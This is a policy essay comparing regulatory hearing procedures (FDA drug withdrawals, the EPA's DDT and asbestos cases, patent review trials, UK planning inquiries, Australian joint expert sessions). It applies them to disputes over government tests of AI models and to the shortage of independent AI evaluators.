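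The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* reports that the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research sent Oncopeptides its notice on 7 July 2023 and gave the company 30 days to ask for a meeting or appeal. Peter Marks, who ran a different FDA centre, decided the appeal for the commissioner on 23 February 2024. The decision also rejected Oncopeptides' request to keep the drug on the market during another study.

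| | Baytril | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does treating poultry create resistant infections in people? | Does the drug prevent early births in any group of women? | Does the drug benefit patients with myeloma? |
| Procedure | Formal hearing before a judge | Public hearing with votes by outside advisers | Written appeal, public comments and the offer of a meeting |
| Oral questioning | Cross-examination of eight witnesses | Questions from the advisers and both sides | No hearing |
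| From proposal to final decision | 57 months | 30 months | 7½ months |
| On sale during the dispute | Yes | Yes | No |

In the table, the written procedure was about four times as fast as the public hearing, but it was used for an easier case, Pepaxto. Oncopeptides had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021, so it had much less to gain from a long dispute. Outside advisers had also voted 14 to 2 in 2022 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The new law sets no deadlines for most of the steps, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

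According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Marks said the new process was more streamlined because it had clear steps and a clear decision-maker, and because there was no need to prepare for another hearing. He had been the judge in the procedure he was assessing. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's work on cancer drugs, was less enthusiastic, noting that the withdrawal still took more than 60 meetings (*New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*).

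Under accelerated approval, a company knows from the start that it must run a confirmatory trial and may lose the approval if the trial fails. This makes a written appeal fairer than it would be if the regulator had chosen the test after the product went on sale.

### When the FDA can refuse a hearing

The law entitles drug companies to an "opportunity for a hearing" when the FDA refuses or withdraws an approval, but most never get a hearing. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that drugs work, and the FDA had to review thousands of drugs that it had approved only for safety. It published standards for an adequate trial and refused hearings to companies whose evidence clearly fell short. Hynson, the maker of Lutrexin, sued.

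In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld this power, ruling that the FDA does not have to hold a hearing if the company's own papers show conclusively that it cannot succeed. The Court compared this to summary judgment, in which a judge decides a lawsuit without a trial because the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. But the Court found that Hynson had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

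Over the following decades the FDA used this power so often that the hearing almost disappeared. The chief executive of Vanda Pharmaceuticals alleged in 2025 that the agency had, for at least a decade, denied every request for a hearing on whether to approve a new drug, as Pharmaceutical Executive reported. His company had a stake in the claim because the FDA had rejected, without a hearing, its 2018 application to market its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag.

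The D.C. Circuit set aside that refusal in August 2025. Judge Garcia (2025), in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, confirmed that the FDA may refuse hearings on new drugs when nobody genuinely disputes a material fact. Here, though, the experts disagreed. Vanda's trials asked people how sleepy or alert they felt, and the FDA argued that these ratings did not measure whether people could function the next day. Vanda's experts cited studies that linked the two. The FDA dismissed the link as an assumption and raised objections that the court found minor, such as the use of Swedish or Chinese volunteers in two of the studies.

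Without deciding who was right, the court held that the agency cannot settle a dispute between experts who give detailed reasons by declaring that there is nothing to discuss. But it accepted the FDA's definition of jet lag, which includes poor functioning the next day as well as lost sleep. The agency could therefore decide what a drug had to treat, but it needed a hearing to resolve a genuine dispute about whether the trials had measured that condition. An AI regulator could likewise set by rule which attackers a threshold covers, and hold hearings only on whether a test represented those attackers.

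The ruling gives regulators another reason to write precise rules. Courts defer more to the FDA's refusal of a hearing when the company has failed a specific requirement than when it has failed a general one. If an AI rule listed the tools and time limit for a test, a regulator could probably refuse a hearing to a developer that submitted 600 trials run with other tools. If the rule only called for "realistic conditions", the developer could get a hearing by submitting a well-argued expert report.

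The FDA reviewed the application again and refused it in January 2026. Vanda's trials had moved people's bedtimes by five or eight hours in a laboratory, and by the company's account, the FDA now objected that this was not enough like a real flight, with its noise, confinement and low oxygen (BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag*). In March the agency agreed to a formal hearing, which Vanda (2026) called the first on a drug approval in over 40 years. FDA's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026) scheduled a preliminary conference for 20 July, about eight years after the application.

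The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) that the ruling could set off an "avalanche" of challenges to refused hearings. But the FDA has continued to refuse them. In March 2026 it denied Vanda a hearing on another drug, a treatment for symptoms of a stomach disorder, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Rejects Hearing for Stomach Paralysis Drug Tradipitant* (2026).

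In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the FDA also asked Congress to replace hearings on refused applications with an appeal modelled on the procedure it used for Pepaxto. Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026) found no such proposal in the earlier budgets it compared, and pointed to the 2027 renewal of the FDA's user fees as an occasion for Congress to consider reforms. Vanda objected that the appeal would be weaker and internal to the agency. The company has an obvious interest, but its case shows a risk in the proposal. FDA officials reviewed Vanda's complaints several times on paper without adequately answering its experts, a failure identified only by an outside court.

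### The DDT hearing

The EPA's best-known hearing, on the insecticide DDT, led to a recommendation that the head of the agency rejected. DDT was cheap and long-lasting, and by the early 1970s American farmers used it mainly on cotton. In January 1971, after the Environmental Defense Fund won a court order, the EPA gave notice that it would cancel the remaining registrations, the licences that allowed companies to sell DDT. The companies demanded a hearing, and the Department of Agriculture supported them.

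The hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972. The parties called 125 witnesses, and the transcript filled more than 9,000 pages. Much of the testimony concerned whether DDT thinned the eggshells of wild birds, whether tumours in mice meant it could cause cancer in people, and whether cotton farmers could manage without it.

In April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping the essential uses of DDT. He found that it was not a cancer hazard to people, that its registered uses did not harm wildlife, and that farmers still needed it. On 14 June the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled the remaining crop uses except those on a few minor crops. He also allowed public health uses to continue.

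Ruckelshaus had the same evidence but treated its gaps differently. Nobody had proved that DDT caused cancer in people, but he regarded the mouse studies as a warning. Because the chemical persisted for years and built up in the food chain, waiting for proof could allow irreversible damage. He also gave less weight to the benefits, since cotton farmers could switch to another insecticide, methyl parathion, which made even a small or uncertain risk harder to justify.

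This was largely a disagreement about how much risk to accept, so seven months of testimony could inform the decision but not settle it. The law let Ruckelshaus decide the case afresh, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in 1973. Critics have complained ever since that he overruled the person who heard the witnesses. That objection is weaker for a judgement about uncertain science than for one about whether a witness was honest, but the decision should still make clear which facts the Administrator disputed and which he merely weighed differently. The FDA's commissioner similarly approved the sweetener aspartame in 1981 against the advice of a scientific board of inquiry, a panel of outside scientists.

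### Cross-examination in chemical rulemaking

The DDT case concerned particular companies' registrations. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress went further and allowed cross-examination when the EPA made general rules to ban or restrict a chemical. Anyone could speak at an informal hearing. If the EPA found a disputed material fact that it needed to resolve, it had to allow rebuttals. It also had to allow cross-examination, under much the same test as in the APA's formal hearings. A court could strike down a rule if the EPA had wrongly refused either.

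The main test was the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos. The agency proposed the ban in January 1986, held 22 days of hearings, and issued the final rule in July 1989. The rule would have phased out most asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA (1991).

The court ruled against the EPA mainly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options than a ban. But it also criticised the EPA for not letting opponents fully cross-examine all its major witnesses. After the hearings ended, the EPA had also filled gaps in its data with exposure estimates borrowed from similar products, and the manufacturers had no chance to challenge them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it held a hearing on a proposed test method and then changed how it scored partial successes,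 because the parties would not have discussed the method it adopted.

The EPA largely gave up on restricting existing chemicals under this part of the Act after 1991. In 2016 Congress removed the informal hearing and cross-examination from the law, leaving written comments as the normal way to challenge a proposal. It also dropped the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome option.

In April 2022 the EPA proposed to ban the one type of asbestos that companies still imported, and it issued the final rule in March 2024. This took less than two years, compared with three and a half for the earlier rule. But the new rule was much narrower, and the agency had already spent several years on a formal assessment of the risk. Removing cross-examination probably contributed less to the change than relaxing the legal test. Companies and public health groups still challenged the rule in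 court, and in mid-2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan within weeks.

### Who gained from the time the disputes took

In all four product cases the agency's final decision matched its staff's original position, and only the DDT examiner recommended otherwise. A few famous cases cannot show how often hearings change results. They leave out the products that companies quietly gave up and the withdrawals that officials never proposed because a hearing would have taken too long. A right to a hearing may have its largest effect in those cases, by giving companies bargaining power.

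Bayer, for example, kept the right to sell Baytril for almost five years after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. Abbott Laboratories, which made the only other fluoroquinolones approved for poultry, gave up its approvals voluntarily. Bayer therefore had the market to itself while it contested the evidence, and Abbott earned nothing from it. If a regulator leaves a disputed AI model in use until the final decision, developers will have a similar reason to ask for every available procedural step.

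Patients could not recover what they lost through the delay over Makena, which doctors could prescribe for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Its side effects include blood clots and depression. Some of the delay over DDT, by contrast, was deliberate. Ruckelshaus postponed the ban until the end of 1972 so that officials could teach farmers to handle methyl parathion, which is far more poisonous than DDT to the people who spray it.

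Delay hurts a company that needs permission to start selling. Vanda could not market Hetlioz for jet lag during the dispute, so the FDA had little reason to hurry. The statute gives the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but by early 2024 Vanda's application had been pending for "almost 2,000 days", according to a court ruling quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*.

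A formal hearing can be quick if the question is narrow. In 2016 the EPA moved to cancel its approval of Bayer's insecticide flubendiamide. It had approved the product on the condition that Bayer would give it up if the agency found the environmental risk unreasonable, and Bayer had refused to do so. Under the pesticide law, the hearing could cover only whether Bayer had met the condition and what should happen to existing stocks. The judge ruled in June, and the EPA's appeals board upheld the cancellation in July, about five months after the EPA moved to cancel.

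An AI regulator could write a similar condition into a licence, requiring the developer to withdraw its model if an official test put the success rate above 20%. Any later hearing would be short. But flubendiamide's hearing was fast partly because Bayer could not use it to challenge the EPA's finding about the risk, and a developer that accepted the same terms would give up its chance to show that the test was wrong.

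## Limited questioning in patent trials, infrastructure examinations and joint expert sessions

A regulator can save time by limiting how the parties question each other's experts, instead of narrowing what the hearing covers as in the flubendiamide case. The NRC did this when it let judges ask most of the questions. American patent judges, British planning examiners and Australian tribunals have each limited questioning in a different way.

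### Patent trials: cross-examination by deposition

Patent examiners sometimes grant a patent on something that an earlier publication had already described or made obvious. Since 2012, anyone except the patent's owner has been able to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to reconsider the patent in a trial called inter partes review. Three judges from the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board decide the case. The law requires them to have scientific ability as well as legal knowledge, so a former electrical engineer may well judge a dispute over a computer chip.

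The challenger files a petition with a sworn declaration from its expert. The owner has up to three months to answer, and the USPTO then has three months to decide whether to institute (open) a trial. It can open one only if the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the owner controls.

Once the trial opens, the owner's lawyers can cross-examine the challenger's expert in a deposition, a recorded session usually held in a law firm's office without a judge. The standard limit is seven hours. The owner then files a declaration from its own expert, whom the challenger's lawyers can question in the same way before filing their reply. The judges read the transcripts and hold a short hearing, often an hour for each side, at which they question the lawyers and the experts normally don't speak. The board must decide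 within a year of opening the trial, or 18 months for good cause, so a typical case takes about a year and a half from petition to decision.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, treats these trials as formal adjudication under the APA. A formal adjudication can therefore include hours of cross-examination without any expert appearing before a judge. The lawyers can still ask follow-up questions, and the judges only have to read the relevant parts of the testimony. But the judges cannot question the expert themselves, so an important question that neither lawyer asked may go unanswered.

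The board occasionally hears a witness live. It did so in K-40 Electronics v. Escort (2014), where the outcome could depend on whether an inventor was telling the truth about when he made his invention. The judges explained that an expert's credibility usually depends less on demeanour than on how plausible their theory is.

The table shows how 875 petitions ended between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026).

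| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The USPTO refused to open a trial | 458 | 52% |
| The parties settled | 111 | 13% |
| The case was dismissed or the owner gave up | 62 | 7% |
| The judges rejected all the disputed claims | 149 | 17% |
| The judges rejected some of them | 46 | 5% |
| The judges upheld all of them | 49 | 6% |

The challenger therefore won at least partly in 195 of the 244 cases (80%) that reached a final decision. The rate is high partly because the USPTO had already turned away the weaker challenges. The loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit, which has upheld the board on every issue in roughly three-quarters of such appeals, by law firms' counts. This is a decent record, but the court accepts the board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so it would leave many mistakes in place.

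### How the patent office closed the gate

Since early 2025, the USPTO has made it much harder to get a trial. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026) describes the first steps. In February 2025 the acting Director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials, in which the office refuses a trial for reasons other than the strength of the challenge. The next month she set up a process for the Director to handle requests for these denials. She also added new grounds for them, including protecting parties' "settled expectations" about older patents.

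John Squires, who became Director in September 2025, took control of decisions on whether to open a trial. According to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*, he also proposed a rule that would limit reviews mainly to claims nobody had challenged in litigation.

The share of petitions that led to a trial fell from about 65% in October 2024 to about 37% in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Most refusals now have little to do with the technical evidence. USPTO's *Trial Stats February 2026* (2026) shows that the office denied 338 of 532 petitions at the discretionary stage in the five months to February. When it judged the merits, it opened a trial in 236 of 302 cases.

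Challengers have responded by filing fewer petitions. The office received 274 in those five months, or about 55 a month. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) reports a total of 395 by the end of June, or about 30 a month since February. Many challengers have turned to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination, in which an examiner reconsiders the patent in correspondence with its owner and the challenger has almost no role after making the request. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) found that these requests had outnumbered new petitions for two quarters in a row. Unified Patents challenges patents on behalf of its members, so it has an interest in easier reviews.

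By reducing the number of trials, the changes presumably gave the judges more time for the board's other appeals. The average wait for those appeals fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026.

The USPTO changed who gets a trial but kept the depositions and the technical judges. An AI developer with a right to depose the government's testers could be in the same position as these challengers if the agency head could refuse to open its case, and it might be unable to appeal the refusal. Unified Patents reads *In re Motorola Solutions*, a Federal Circuit decision from November 2025, as suggesting that courts may be unable to review the Director's discretion.

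### Sizewell B and the Planning Act 2008

In January 1983 a public inquiry opened into whether Britain's state-owned electricity generator could build a nuclear power station, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a senior lawyer, presided as inspector, and the two sides' lawyers cross-examined each other's witnesses. The inquiry sat for 340 days, until March 1985, and received some 5,000 documents, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. Layfield delivered most of his report in December 1986 and the rest in January 1987, according to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*. He recommended approval, and the government approved the station in March 1987, 50 months after the inquiry opened.

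The costs attributed to the energy department, or recoverable from the generator, came to about £2.5 million. A minister told Parliament that the full cost was several times higher, because that figure left out what the generator and the objectors had spent (Hansard, 2002). Objectors had to pay for their own lawyers and experts.

The inquiry was long partly because the government had asked Layfield to consider the need for the station, its safety, its radioactive waste and its local effects. While the inquiry was still sitting, *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry* described it as turning into something like a commission of investigation. One MP argued in Hansard that Parliament was the better place to settle the wider policy questions.

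This questioning did not guarantee a good decision. In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay counted 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection, and concluded that the inquiry got the answer wrong. He thought the station would have been uneconomic even if wholesale electricity prices had been twice as high. Kay was writing about 15 years later, whereas the inspector had to rely on forecasts, but his account suggests that two years of hearings could not make up for uncertain predictions about costs and prices. The later inquiry into a fifth terminal at Heathrow Airport sat for more than 500 days.

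The *Planning Act 2008* (2008) replaced these inquiries for major infrastructure. Ministers first set out general policy, such as the need for new power stations, in national policy statements. An examiner or a panel then considers each project, and the Act allows them to disregard objections that concern the merits of the policy. An AI regulator that set its test method by rule would divide the work in the same way.

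The examination is mostly written. Objectors file their comments, the examiner sends out questions, and each party can respond to the others' answers. The examiner must arrange an oral hearing on a specific issue only if one is needed to examine the issue adequately or to give someone a fair chance to put their case. Objectors can also ask for an open hearing where they can state their views.

Under section 94 of the *Planning Act 2008*, the examiner normally asks the questions at any hearing and decides whether an objector may question a speaker, and for how long. The examiner allows an objector's questions only if they are necessary to test the evidence properly or to keep the hearing fair. The examination must finish within six months unless the minister extends it. The examiner then has three months to report, and the minister has three more to decide.

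The two Sizewell projects can be compared directly because the second, Sizewell C, went through the new procedure. Its examination ran from April to October 2021, and the minister approved the project in July 2022, 15 months after the examination began. Some of the time saved came from narrower questions, since government policy already supported new nuclear stations.

However, the examiners had not resolved everything by the deadline. They reported that the source of the station's permanent water supply was still undecided, and they advised against approval until it was settled. The minister approved the project anyway, and a campaign group lost its court challenge.

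The Act took away objectors' right to cross-examine a developer's experts, which environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth tried to keep when the bill was before Parliament. Objectors also lost the chance to argue at the examination that the country does not need the project. Six months is a short time for a village group to read and answer thousands of pages. But few such groups could have paid a barrister for 340 days, whereas anyone can object by letter.

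The Act has also not kept the whole process short. The UK government reported in 2023 that the average time to obtain consent had risen from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021, although examinations were still limited to six months. Much of the increase came while developers prepared their applications. If a regulator limits its hearings to a few weeks, the parties may likewise take longer to prepare.

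### Joint expert sessions in Australia

Australian judges turned to joint expert evidence, nicknamed the "hot tub", because many were unhappy with the experts they heard. In a 1999 survey, 35% of judges thought bias was the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35% chose the way lawyers or experts presented or tested the evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"*.

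The best-documented joint expert sessions took place at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to federal government decisions until 2024 and could replace a decision with its own. *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (2004), by the tribunal's president, Garry Downes, explains when it used these sessions. The case had to depend mainly on expert evidence, and the experts had to come from similar fields, have similar levels of expertise and address the same issues. The tribunal considered the parties' wishes but made the final decision.

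In the fullest version of a joint expert session, each expert first writes a report. The experts then meet, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they take the oath together. Each expert explains their position on the disputed points, comments on the others' views and asks them questions, and the judge can step in at any time. Finally, the lawyers can question any of the experts, including their own. The law professor Gary Edmond watched many sessions and found, in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009), that this last stage resembled an ordinary cross-examination, except that a lawyer could ask a second expert to comment on the first one's answer.

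Joint expert sessions can cover a lot of evidence quickly. When two zoos wanted to import eight Asian elephants, the tribunal heard 16 experts on animal behaviour in four days. Downes (2006), in *The Use of Expert Witnesses in Court and International Arbitration Processes*, recalled that some had worked in zoos and others in the wild, and that their views differed widely. Two experts in Britain could meet only by telephone, yet they produced a detailed list of points of agreement and disagreement. The hearing averaged a quarter of a day per expert, compared with about 1.7 days per witness at the Sizewell B inquiry, although that inquiry covered much more.

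A dispute over the boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region took five weeks instead of an estimated six months, though nobody knows how accurate that estimate was.

### What the evaluations found

The tribunal completed its own study in 2005. It considered close to 200 cases in New South Wales and used joint evidence in 48 of them. All but one of those cases involved medical evidence about injured workers or veterans (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006). The tribunal's members were satisfied with the procedure in nearly all the cases. Most thought the procedure improved the evidence and made it easier to compare (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2007). In most cases hearings were shorter or the same length, but individual experts tended to spend longer giving evidence. Most lawyers and experts were also satisfied overall.

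These results are encouraging but limited. The members who rated the procedure had also chosen which cases to use it in, and the study measured their satisfaction, not whether they reached the right answer. It is also unclear whether joint evidence encourages people to settle. By early 2004, at least 37 cases chosen for a joint session had ended without one, mostly through settlement, but many of these might have settled anyway.

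English judges tried the procedure next. Hazel Genn's *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot* (2012) draws on 16 questionnaires from the judges, lawyers and experts in three trials. In a boundary dispute over about 10 centimetres, the judge thought the session had halved the court time. Barristers tended to find the procedure less rigorous than ordinary cross-examination, while judges, solicitors and experts disagreed about this. They also disagreed about whether it saved the parties money, partly because experts charge for a whole day even if they finish by lunchtime. The pilot's guidelines advised against using joint evidence where an expert's credibility or independence was in doubt.

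A larger English study followed, the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). It drew on the views of judges, lawyers and experts who had used the procedure. According to the law firm Stewarts, the study found that the procedure improved the quality of expert evidence and saved court time. But the judges acknowledged that most of the saving was at the trial itself (Stewarts, 2016, in a second article).

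Edmond was more sceptical. In 2007 and 2008 he formally interviewed more than 50 experts, lawyers, judges and court workers in New South Wales. Most of the experts liked the sessions because they could explain themselves properly and expose opponents they considered incompetent. Lawyers were less keen, and one barrister said the new procedures did not save money. Edmond pointed out that the experts' meetings and joint reports make a case more expensive to prepare. One expert estimated that clients' costs had risen by 150%, although the court's costs seemed to have fallen.

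Edmond found little evidence that experts become less partisan when they sit beside their colleagues. In one case the session "degenerated ... into an interdisciplinary brawl", in the judge's words, and in another the experts couldn't agree on what they had said at their own meeting. He thought that lawyers who lost control of the discussion would start choosing experts unlikely to concede anything. In private meetings, two experts can also agree on a point for reasons of their own, and nobody can easily reopen it.

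He was more positive about communication. Experts can give longer answers in their own words, and a judge can compare their views on one topic before moving to the next. However, the format may also favour confident speakers, and one barrister worried that personality would count for more than logic. A judge who rewards experts for making concessions could also be misled, because an expert who concedes small points may still be wrong about the main one.

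Joint evidence is still in use despite these criticisms. The tribunal's successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), devotes part of its new practice direction on expert evidence to the procedure, starting with the experts' conference.

### One AI test under each design

In the worked example, the developer records 6 successes in 60 trials and the regulator records 18. Suppose the regulator's testers gave the model a debugger and four hours per trial, while the developer gave it no debugger and at most one hour. The regulator's tester also tried five prompts on the same tasks beforehand, kept the one that worked best, and did not log these attempts. Each side has two experts, one who ran its tests and one who studies how real attackers work.

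Under the patent procedure, the developer's lawyer has seven hours to question the tester and could ask how she chose her prompt. If she said she had tried five, the developer could argue that the 30% success rate is too high, because the prompt that did best on these tasks may have done so partly by luck and would probably do worse on new ones. The judges would read her answer in the transcript, but they might learn less about why the two scores differ, because the experts would respond to each other only through declarations and each side could choose which new trials to report.

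A planning-style examiner could investigate the gap by asking for 60 trials with only the debugger and 60 with only the longer time limit, since neither side has run those combinations. If the model succeeded 17 times with only the debugger and 7 times with only the extra time, the debugger would explain most of the gap. Outside security researchers could tell the examiner in writing that attackers can download a similar debugger for free. But the examiner might never ask about discarded prompts, and the developer would need permission to question the tester.

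In a joint session, the two testers would probably notice both differences at their first meeting, and they could agree to run the missing combinations together. The hearing could then concentrate on whether real attackers would use a debugger, which the other two experts are best qualified to discuss. One tester might well ask the other how she chose her prompt, since engineers often want to know. But if she was evasive, a polite discussion between colleagues would be a poor way to get the truth.

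The costs in the table are rough estimates. They leave out the experts' first reports, which every design needs, and the new trials, which might take each tester two more days. The estimate for the joint session assumes the same pace as in the elephant case, in which the tribunal heard four experts a day.

| Design | Work for each expert | Total for four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Patent trial | Two days to prepare for the deposition, one to testify, one to help question an opponent and two to write a reply | 24 days |
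| Infrastructure examination | Two days for each of two rounds of written questions, and one at a hearing | 20 days |
| Joint session | One day for the meeting and joint statement, one to prepare and one at the hearing | 12 days |

The joint session has the lowest total on these assumptions, but its advantage depends on the meeting going well. One expert told Edmond that exchanging edits to a joint report could be "endless". If the experts each spent three more days arguing over the wording of their statement, the total would match the patent procedure's.

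## Who decides when few experts are independent

All three designs for the debugger dispute need two experts on each side and someone competent to choose between them. Few people could fill these roles, and many of them have worked, or might want to work, for the companies whose models are in dispute.

### How many evaluators there are

Britain has the largest government testing body, the AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 it had more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, CAISI, and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing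 left for computing.

Pay is part of the problem. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the government wants to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

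CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the administration had renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

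The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy officials. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The experts serve two-year terms alongside their other work.

Outside government, only a few organisations regularly test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. They include METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. They need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Uuk cites research showing that they can usually only send the model prompts, without seeing its internal workings. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. An evaluator that publishes harsh results may worry about getting access to the next model.

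Governments can have the same worry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to demand a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute got its access back only after 17 days.

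The three researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018, all then at OpenAI, show how small the field is. Geoffrey Irving is now the British institute's chief scientist, Paul Christiano was head of AI safety at CAISI as of July, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. METR began inside a research organisation that Christiano founded. If Anthropic and the US government disputed an evaluation, Amodei and Christiano could be on opposite sides, and Irving, their former colleague, would be an obvious choice as the neutral expert.

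### How the shortage affects each procedure

The main shortage is of eligible people, not working hours. The patent-style procedure in the debugger example would take about 12 days of the regulator's experts' time, so ten such disputes a year would take 120 days, or roughly half of one person's working year.

Suppose a testing body has 100 technical staff, of whom 20 understand cyberattack tests. If five of those 20 ran the disputed test and five others have worked for the developer or own its shares, 10 are left. All 10 are colleagues of the people who ran the test, so they could testify for the regulator but would make poor judges.

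The shortage of independent experts affects formal hearings most, because they need experts as witnesses for both sides and preferably as adjudicators too. The regulator's best witness is often the person who would otherwise be testing the next model. Developers have plenty of experts on staff, but none are independent. Outside groups are worst off because they may have to find someone willing to criticise a possible future employer.

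A written procedure needs fewer experts, since the team that ran the test can also draft the regulator's answers. But the regulator's mistakes may go unnoticed, particularly those that favour the developer. If the regulator's testers gave the model too little time and recorded only 6 successes in 60 trials, the developer would have no reason to object, and only an outside expert with access to the logs might point out the error. If the error had inflated the number of successes instead, the developer's engineers would have looked for it immediately.

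### Generalist judges and technical judges

Generalist judges need no scarce expertise and are well suited to disputes about conduct or the meaning of a document. Disputes about measurement are harder for them. In 1911 the American judge Learned Hand complained, in a ruling on a patent for purified adrenaline, that the law let someone ignorant of basic chemistry settle such questions. Research on how judges handle expert evidence suggests that his complaint is still fair.

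In 1962, Congress authorised the nuclear regulator to use three-member licensing boards as an alternative. One member must be qualified to run hearings, and the other two must have technical or other relevant qualifications. Bollwerk argued for these boards in his 2000 memo, though his own panel supplied their judges.

Bollwerk argued that a lawyer who works in a technical field becomes familiar with it, but that this is no substitute for years of study and practice. The NRC's informal hearings usually had a single legal judge, with a technical judge as an assistant. If hearings became oral, the legal judge would have to keep stopping for the assistant to suggest questions. Bollwerk thought a technical judge should ask them directly and share in the decision. He also reported that parties and members of the public had repeatedly welcomed having technically trained judges, and he thought such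 judges would matter more if objectors lost some of their power to question witnesses.

His last point is about confidence, and he gave no evidence that the boards decide more accurately. But his reasons are persuasive for disputes over AI evaluations. A technical judge who heard that the testers had made "minor formatting edits" to a prompt would probably ask to see them. The patent office also uses technical judges.

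A technical judge's private knowledge can also cause trouble. She might believe from her own work that a debugger adds little to a model's success rate, and so give the regulator's score more weight. If she never mentions this, neither side can show her that newer models use debuggers much better. The 1978 ruling against the EPA, whose scientists had filled gaps in the record after the hearing, suggests that technical judges should state such beliefs at the hearing and let the parties respond.

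### Standing advisory committees

A regulator can keep a standing committee of outside experts so that it doesn't have to find new ones for each dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress wrote into law in 1957 after the dispute over the Fermi reactor. By statute, the committee advises on the hazards of reactors and "the adequacy of proposed safety standards", according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The NRC says the members cover fields from accident analysis to materials science. The commission also advertises for particular skills. For example, a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) sought a new member who understood novel reactor designs.

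The committee's work will probably shrink soon. On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy", according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The NRC would no longer have to send it licence renewals, and the committee would lose its regular reviews of the agency's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The commission could still ask for its advice. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

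The law allows up to 15 members, but only nine have served over the past year, and the rule sets a minimum of seven. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, spoke favourably of the change. Concentrating scarce experts on new problems makes sense, and an AI regulator might do the same. But an advisory committee is also useful when it raises a problem nobody asked about, and the NRC is giving it fewer chances to do that. The agency estimates that it will save less than $400,000 a year.

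A standing committee on AI could help most before any dispute starts, by reviewing the regulator's test methods. It would be less suited to settling a dispute over a particular test, because the parties may have no chance to challenge what members say in private. The FDA's advisory committees avoid this problem by discussing disputed products in public and voting, as they did with Makena.

### Experts chosen for one dispute

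Federal judges in the US can appoint their own expert instead of relying on the parties' experts, but they rarely do. When the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed judges about three decades ago, only about a fifth had ever appointed one. Those who had almost always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice. This gives the appointed expert a great deal of power, so in a small field the parties would probably fight hard over the appointment.

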